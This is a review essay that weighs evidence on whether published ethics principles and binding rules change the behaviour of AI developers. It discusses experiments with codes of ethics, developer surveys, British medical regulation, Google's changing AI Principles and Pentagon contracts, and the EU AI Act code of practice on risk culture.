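Page (2012), in *The four principles*, tested whether the weight people give to each principle predicts their judgements. She asked 94 first-year psychology students at an Australian university to read four medical cases, including one about a blood transfusion for a child of Jehovah's Witnesses and one about a patient's right to end their own life. The students rated how ethical the action in each case was and whether they would do the same.

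The students then compared principles two at a time and said which mattered more, and by how much. Page used Beauchamp and Childress's four principles and added confidentiality and truth-telling. From the 15 comparisons, she calculated the weight each student gave each principle. Non-maleficence had the highest average weight, at 0.25, while the others ranged from 0.12 to 0.16.

Page found no statistically significant correlation between how highly students ranked a principle and how they judged a case. Students who cared most about autonomy, for example, did not tend to judge the end-of-life case differently from those who cared little about it. Among the 24 pairings of a principle with a case, the strongest correlation was only 0.17 in size. Page also found no such pattern in what the students said they would do.

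The study measured existing attitudes in people who had not joined any profession, so it has limited bearing on Seger's argument. The students' weights also varied little, which makes correlations harder to detect, and many of their comparisons were inconsistent. A principle can also help someone notice a problem without settling how to resolve it. Two students might both notice that the child's welfare conflicts with the parents' wishes in the transfusion case, then disagree for reasons that no general ranking captures.

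Page suggests that principles may work indirectly, by shaping moral norms, which she defines as the personal obligation people feel to act in a certain way. She cites earlier research linking beneficence to such norms about organ donation. This resembles the route Seger proposes, but Page did not measure norms herself.

### Showing developers a code of ethics

Computing has better experiments, because researchers can randomly choose who sees a code of ethics. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Each participant imagined starting work as lead developer at a fictional company. The researchers told about half of them that the company's culture was based on the ACM's code of ethics, and showed them a short version with a link to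 the full text. They told the others only that the culture was based on "strong ethical standards".

Everyone then considered 11 scenarios, most based on questions that developers had posted online. For each one, they chose between two actions or said they were unsure. In one scenario, they could take company data home on a personal hard drive or stay late at the office. None of the 29 students who saw the code chose to take the data home, and only one of the 34 other students did. Across all 11 scenarios, McNamara and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between those who had seen the code and those who hadn't, among either students or professionals.

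The comparison is narrower than the title suggests. Both groups had heard that their new employer cared about ethics, so the experiment compared a written code with a general cue about culture and could not detect an effect shared by both. Perhaps the cue made everyone more careful and the code added nothing, which would fit Seger's emphasis on culture, or perhaps neither made any difference. A third group that heard nothing about ethics would have helped to separate these possibilities.

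The groups were also small, with about 50 professionals in each, so even a gap of 15 percentage points on a single scenario would usually not have been statistically significant. Experiments in other fields have had mixed results. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies in which people made fewer unethical decisions when a code was present, and two that found no significant effect.

One of their side findings recalls the medical history. A scenario asked participants whether they would write software to cheat a test, as engineers at Volkswagen had done to pass emissions inspections. Nineteen students mentioned that scandal afterwards, and none of them had agreed to write the software, while 12 of the other 44 had. The researchers did not randomly assign students to learn about Volkswagen, and students who follow such news may be more scrupulous anyway. Still, mentioning a vivid case of wrongdoing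 was associated with better answers and seeing the code of ethics was not, so it would be worth testing whether teaching such cases works.

Kluge Corrêa, William Santos and colleagues (2025), in *Codes of ethics in IT*, ran a larger trial with 225 IT students and professionals. They presented the ACM code in a multimedia format to a randomly chosen group, then gave everyone ethical dilemmas and questions about their own morality. Again, the two groups' answers did not differ significantly. The researchers call their intervention passive and recommend testing more active kinds of exposure.

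Both experiments tested a single exposure. They are good evidence against the idea that reading a code will change a developer's decisions, which matters because the ACM says its code is meant as a basis for ethical decisions. But Seger never expected much from posting principles on a wall. Her claim is about a community that discusses them for years, until colleagues expect certain conduct of one another. To test that, researchers would have to follow teams over a long period, have some of them debate principles regularly, and compare the products they build. Such a study would be slow and expensive, and companies might not cooperate. Without one, the long-term effect Seger describes is possible but has little evidence to support it, and the failure of short exposures does not add any.

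### Vocabulary and design decisions

Seger also says that a shared vocabulary affects which solutions developers consider. Cociancig, Heuer and Breiter (2024), in *AI Ethics Unwrapped*, came closer to observing this than the experiments did. They held workshops in which developers in Germany designed prototypes of AI tools for hypothetical uses, and analysed the results with categories from established AI ethics guidelines. They found that the developers knew of ethical principles and that ethics had "a strong influence" on their design decisions. Developers made technical changes to benefit the people who would use a system or be affected by it.

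This conflicts with the experiments less than it seems to. McNamara and colleagues tested whether showing people a code of ethics changes their answers, while the workshops examined concerns that developers already had. A developer who already cares about privacy may design for it in a workshop, but a code that tells her to do so may not change her answers. The workshops therefore support Seger's view that people with ethical concerns in mind build different things. They do not show where the concerns came from, which could be published principles, data protection law, university courses or ordinary decency. The workshop products were also hypothetical, so no customers were waiting for them.

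Whether principles have given the industry a common language is a separate question. Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, counted words in 424 articles that OpenAI published on its website between December 2015 and July 2025. Only 16 articles contained "ethics" or a related word, and 11 of those did so just once. In 2024, "ethics" and related words appeared 7 times, "risk" 386 times and "safe" or "safety" 687 times. The researchers conclude that safety and risk dominate OpenAI's public communication, which doesn't use the vocabulary of academic ethics.

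A count of public articles cannot show how engineers talk among themselves, and an article can discuss fairness or privacy without using the word "ethics". "Safety" is also arguably related to "do no harm". So OpenAI does have a shared vocabulary of values, but it is narrower than the one in the published lists of principles. If Seger is right that words direct attention, this should worry her, because someone who thinks mainly about safety may not ask who is missing from the training data.

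### What developers know and do

Ignorance of the principles is not the main obstacle. Baldwin, Ghanavati and Wörsdörfer (2025), in *Understanding Ethical Practices in AI*, surveyed 414 people in 43 countries, most of them members of AI development teams, in August and September 2024. Among the 307 who had experience developing AI, 92% were at least somewhat familiar with data protection and privacy as a principle, 89% with transparency and 88% with accountability. The least familiar principle was democracy and the rule of law, at 76%. About 68% said they always or often considered AI ethics principles in their work, and 12% said they rarely or never did.

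People who were more familiar with the principles also reported using them more. This is consistent with Seger's view, but also with the view that people learn about principles because their job already requires them to. The survey relies on people's own descriptions of their attitudes and habits at one moment, and most people would rather say that they consider ethics than that they don't. Baldwin and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. To avoid mainly attracting people who already cared about ethics, they didn't mention ethics when they asked for participants' consent.

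The link looked weaker when the researchers asked about something more concrete. Requirements analysts, who write the documents that specify what a system must do, reported how often they included ethics principles in them. Analysts who knew the principles better seemed to include them more often, but the association was not significant once the researchers corrected for the number of tests they had run. The study included only 39 analysts, so this is weak evidence of a link at best.

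Sixty percent of managers said their company trained employees in AI ethics. Repeated training is closer to what Seger has in mind than reading a code once, but managers' reports that training takes place do not measure its effect.

Evidence from interviews is less encouraging. Baldwin and colleagues summarise two earlier interview studies in which most AI developers knew about ethical problems but lacked the training and support to deal with them consistently, and often relied on informal advice from colleagues. This helps Seger's case in one respect, because informal advice could spread a professional culture, but it could equally spread the view that ethics is somebody else's job. Baldwin and colleagues also cite a review of 38 papers in which many practitioners were unsure who was responsible for ethical failures, and developers passed the responsibility to users or senior managers.

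Harrison, Ajjan and colleagues (2025) interviewed managers and executives for *Bridging the gap* and found that companies had not implemented ethical principles as widely as one might expect. People discussed the principles but did not necessarily consider them when making decisions. This is awkward for Seger because she emphasises discussion so heavily.

Their second study, a survey of AI developers, is more favourable to Seger's view. It found that the development of ethical AI programs is affected by developers' attitudes to technology, their confidence in their own abilities, and "subjective norms", which are their beliefs about what the people who matter to them expect. This supports the later part of Seger's mechanism, in which norms influence conduct, but the survey measured norms that developers already perceived and did not test whether principles had created them. Harrison and colleagues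 advise managers to take the lead by communicating the principles to developers as rules.

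## Do principles and binding rules strengthen each other?

Seger's dual approach depends on a link between norms and conduct. It also depends on her claims that a binding rule works better when the people it binds share the values behind it, and that rules help to build those values. Most of the evidence on both claims comes from outside AI.

### How a rule can backfire

Seger takes part of her argument from Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks. In *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence*, Baum (2017) distinguishes extrinsic measures, which constrain or reward developers whether or not they care about the measure's aim, from intrinsic measures, which try to make them care about it.

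Extrinsic measures usually rest on the assumption that developers would not choose the beneficial design themselves, so somebody has to check on them and punish those who disobey. Whether a measure succeeds can depend on how developers react to it. Most developers who accept its aim will comply without being watched, but those who resent it may do as little as possible or even defy it. Baum's example of success is the law that makes dog owners clean up after their dogs, which people generally obey although the authorities rarely enforce it. His example of failure is a proposed American ban on flag burning, which some people think would lead to more burning in protest.

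Seger's worry about tedious checklists fits this account. An outside incentive may also, more subtly, weaken a motive people already had. In a 1971 paper that Baum cites, the psychologist Edward Deci reported experiments suggesting that students who had been paid to solve puzzles spent less of their free time on them once the pay stopped. Similarly, a developer who used to test for bias out of conscience might start testing only what the auditor asks about.

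Baum expects intrinsic measures to be powerful. He suggests cultivating norms, using messengers whom developers respect, presenting beneficial AI in a more appealing way and stigmatising harmful designs. But he found little research on AI developers and had to draw on work from fields such as environmental protection. The dog example is also a favourable case for the theory, because neighbours can see who leaves a mess on the pavement. Few people outside a company can see that a team skipped a test, so disapproval would have to come from the team's own colleagues.

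### Having a code and enforcing it

Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño (2010), in *Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels*, pooled more than 30 years of research on unethical decisions at work. They treated having a code of conduct and enforcing it as separate factors. Merely having a code had no detectable effect on unethical choices, but people made fewer such choices where the organisation enforced its code. This fits the experiments in which showing developers the ACM code changed little.

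The same analysis gives some support to Seger's emphasis on culture. Unethical choices were more common where employees described a climate of self-interest, and less common where they described concern for others or respect for rules. But much of this research is correlational. A company that enforces its code may also hire more carefully or have better managers, and any of these could explain the difference.

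To test Seger's claim that shared values make a rule work better, researchers have to apply one rule to different people, as *Good apples in good barrels* (2020) did. Participants in a laboratory saw a code of conduct and then had a chance to earn extra money by breaking it. Those who had seen the code strictly enforced behaved better on average, but the improvement occurred only among the more conscientious participants. In a second study, a survey of working adults, enforcement seemed to work by drawing attention to what others approve of, again only among the conscientious.

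This fits the pattern Seger predicts, except that the study measured conscientiousness, not whether participants agreed with the code. Conscientiousness is a fairly stable personality trait, roughly a tendency to be dutiful and organised. The study therefore shows that a rule's effect can depend on the person, but not that teaching principles would produce more people who respond to rules. The researchers advised employers to enforce codes strictly and *hire* conscientious people, or else to look for enforcement methods that work on everyone. Strict enforcement had the least effect on the people who presumably needed it most, which is also a difficulty for regulators.

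### What managers say after reading about regulation

The converse claim, that rules help to build values, has been the subject of a large experiment on AI. Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues (2022), in *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concern*, surveyed more than a thousand managers in the United States. They randomly assigned some managers to a control group and gave the others one of four pieces of information:

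- a possible general law on AI, like the proposed Algorithmic Accountability Act
- regulation by the agency for the manager's industry, such as the Food and Drug Administration for healthcare
- existing law that already applied to AI, including liability for negligence and civil rights law
- data privacy law like California's

The managers then rated the importance of several ethical issues and gave the number of business processes in which they would adopt AI in the following year. The average was about 3.4.

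Reading about regulation generally made managers rate ethical issues as more important, though not every effect was statistically significant. All four kinds of information raised managers' concern about safety and reduced the number of processes in which they intended to use AI, but none raised concern about layoffs. According to Brookings' *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?*, a summary by the researchers, this trade-off between ethical concern and AI use was sharper in smaller firms. It appeared in healthcare and retail but not in the car and transport industries.

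Managers also divided an imaginary AI budget. In three of the four groups that read about regulation, they gave two to three percentage points more to AI strategy, which on average took about 15% of the budget. They mostly offset this by spending less on training current employees to use AI and on buying AI software.

The third group is the most informative because these managers had only read a reminder of laws that already bound them. Attention alone can evidently change what managers say matters. Seger makes a similar claim about principles, although this reminder was about law. But a manager who rates safety higher after reading about negligence may be thinking of lawsuits and may care no more about the people an accident would hurt. The survey can't distinguish these motives. It also measured intentions immediately after the reading, so it provides little evidence about whether the concern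 lasts or changes what a company does.

### How ethics and law can help or hinder each other

Delacroix and Wagner (2021), in *Constructing a mutually supportive interface between ethics and regulation*, use the longer history available in British medicine to argue against seeing ethics and regulation as rivals in the same domain. They agree with the critics that companies often promote ethics to avoid regulation, but they fear that people who see through this will give up on professional ethics altogether.

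British courts long judged medical negligence by the Bolam test, from a 1957 case. A doctor was not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion, even a minority, accepted what the doctor had done. The profession's culture therefore determined what the law required. Critics complained that judges had left ethical questions to doctors, and the courts no longer use the test to decide which risks a doctor must disclose. A shared culture can therefore weaken a rule as well as strengthen it. If a court judged AI developers by what other developers normally do, a careless industry would be held to a low standard.

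Delacroix and Wagner find a better model in the later development of the General Medical Council, which keeps the register of British doctors. Until 1995 its guidance mainly covered misconduct that might cost doctors their registration. It then began to describe good practice. In mental health law, tribunals that review whether a hospital may keep detaining a patient must include lay members. In both cases the law leaves doctors some discretion, but the profession has to explain how they should use it, and outsiders have a say.

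Delacroix and Wagner want professional bodies in computing to develop standards with the public, backed by sanctions and ordinary regulation. They fault the ACM and IEEE for leaving the consequences of a breach unclear. They also examine Bill 29, a 2019 proposal in Quebec to extend the licensing of engineers to some work on computer systems. Quebec's professional code already provides for public disciplinary councils, and the ACM has nothing comparable. But the proposal could have covered almost any computer system, and a coalition that included Microsoft lobbied against it. Delacroix and Wagner would start with a few high-risk uses, such as data tools for political campaigns, and extend the requirement slowly.

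The history of medical regulation makes it believable that principles and binding rules support each other, as Seger describes, but it also shows how much that support depended on institutions. The General Medical Council gained real regulatory power only fairly late, so AI may not always lack such a body. However, Delacroix and Wagner admit that nobody has shown that developers and the public could build one together.

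### Google's AI Principles

Google shows what can happen when a company has principles and staff who care about them, but no outside rule holding it to them. In 2018 thousands of its employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract. In June 2018 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published a set of AI Principles with seven broad aims, such as being socially beneficial and avoiding unfair bias. He also listed applications Google would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. Google would still work with the military in areas such as cybersecurity and search and rescue.

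The order of events matters for Seger's argument. Google's staff objected before the principles appeared, and the principles recorded a norm that was already strong enough to lose Google a contract. The four medical principles likewise appeared after doctors and courts had begun to change.

Once published, though, the principles had some influence of their own. In October 2018 Google dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit its AI Principles. Google also lacked some of the security certifications the contract required, so the principles may not have been decisive. In 2024 nearly 200 employees of Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, signed a letter against military contracts, arguing that such work went against the AI Principles. The principles gave these employees the shared vocabulary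 Seger describes. They could accuse the company of breaking its own promise, which is harder to dismiss than a complaint about personal values.

Google's AI principles used to list applications it would not pursue. Google removed that list in February 2025, and no regulator had to approve the change. The new principles instead promise human oversight and respect for international law and human rights. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, another senior executive, wrote that democracies should lead the development of AI and that companies and governments with shared values should work together to support national security.

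EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that on 1 May 2026 the US Department of War named Google and seven other companies in agreements to use AI on classified networks. *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of a BBC investigation, says the Pentagon may use Google's models for any lawful government purpose. The agreement rules out domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons only where they lack appropriate human oversight and control. Andreas Kirsch, a researcher who resigned from Google DeepMind in October, told the BBC that Google seemed to have no power to veto how the Pentagon used its AI.

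Other staff had tried to prevent the deal. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner describes opposing it internally while senior managers insisted that Google would not give in. He says that the company never evaluated the framework he proposed, and that after it signed the deal, Hassabis maintained that the AI Principles "haven't changed". René Mayrhofer, a principal engineer in Android security and self-described pacifist, also left over defence partnerships, according to TechSpot's *Android engineer leaves Google amid concerns over defense partnerships*. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind, resigned in October 2026. In *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, Biddle (2026) stresses that she objected to current military contracts, not to speculative dangers from future AI.

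Google told the BBC that it reviews public-sector contracts through a consistent process, which includes checking them against its AI Principles. Both this statement and the one Turner attributes to Hassabis are easier to defend because the wording of the principles is now so broad. A reader could check a contract against a promise not to build weapons, but Google, the Pentagon and a worried engineer can disagree about whether human oversight is "appropriate".

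### Culture or commercial pressure?

Liguori told the BBC that she had felt ashamed to work at Google. On Seger's account, shame is one of the feelings that lead people to follow a norm they have internalised, and Liguori still held this norm more than a year after Google removed the pledge. Some of Google's staff therefore held values that did not depend on what the company's website promised. It is unclear how many did, because a handful of resignations is little evidence about the thousands who stayed.

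But the norm changed these people's career decisions without changing the contract. Each resignation also leaves the company with one fewer person to object to the next deal. Social pressure in a profession normally works by making offenders unwelcome, but at Google the objectors felt unwelcome. Liguori said that colleagues feared reprisals and career damage if they spoke up. Google replied that it has safe channels for raising concerns and forbids retaliation.

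Money is only one possible explanation for all of this. Military customers are valuable, and seven other companies were ready to sign similar agreements, so Google could expect a rival to take whatever it refused. Political pressure also played a part if Turner is right that the Pentagon tried to intimidate Anthropic, a competing AI company. And the executives may sincerely have changed their minds about what democracies need. Outsiders cannot tell how much each of these mattered. In all three cases, however, managers made the decision, and changing the developers' culture does not change managers' incentives.

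Delacroix and Wagner quote an older joke that "evil" in Google's unofficial motto, "Don't be evil", meant whatever Sergey Brin, one of the founders, said was evil. They distinguish accountability as a personal virtue from accountability as a mechanism, in which someone must explain their conduct to a body that can impose consequences. Turner similarly complains that Google was building a powerful technology on "personal trust". These points don't refute Seger, who never thought that principles could govern AI by themselves. A law against certain uses would have bound Google even if it changed its web page, but the customer here was a government, and it is hard to rely on a government to restrict uses it is paying for.

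### A rule about culture

The European Union has since tried to address company culture through regulation. Its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose AI models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", large-scale dangers such as help with making biological weapons or a loss of human control over AI. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice, written by independent experts, that explains how companies can meet these duties. In its safety and security chapter, signatories commit to "promote a healthy risk culture" and to take steps to ensure that the people responsible for these risks take a "reasoned and balanced approach" to them.

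The code gives examples of what would indicate such a culture:

- Leaders explain the company's safety framework to staff.
- Staff can challenge decisions about systemic risk.
- Those who assess risks have enough independence, and incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking.
- Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns and know how to do so.
- Staff use the internal reporting channels, and the company acts on their reports.
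- The company tells workers every year about its whistleblower policy.
- It does not retaliate against workers who give the authorities information about systemic risks.

The code is voluntary, and the AI Act contains no duty to have a healthy risk culture. But a company can rely on the code to show that it meets its legal duties, and one that doesn't sign has to show this another way. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The legal duties took effect in August 2025, but the Act gave the Commission no power to fine companies for breaching them until August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

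As of late 2026, there appears to be no public, independent measurement of whether the provision has changed any signatory's culture. That is unsurprising so soon after enforcement began, and a company's promise to comply would prove little. The anonymous surveys could eventually provide better evidence. If companies asked the same questions each year and let outsiders see the answers, researchers could compare the trend with reported incidents and with firms that had not signed. But the code lists such surveys as one example among several, so a signatory can choose other ways to show a healthy culture.

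The provision resembles the dual approach in pairing legal duties with an effort to change how developers think and behave, although there is no sign that Seger's paper influenced it. It relies much less on principles than she does, concentrating on pay, independence and protection from reprisals rather than on discussion of values such as beneficence and fairness. This focus also partly addresses Mittelstadt's complaint that AI ethics neglects organisations. Developers who already worry about a model could speak up more safely under these rules, even if some of their colleagues don't share their concerns.

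The protection is limited, as the Google case shows. It covers systemic risks, and the AI Act exempts AI systems supplied exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An engineer who objects to a Pentagon contract on moral grounds would probably get little protection, even though her employer has signed the code.
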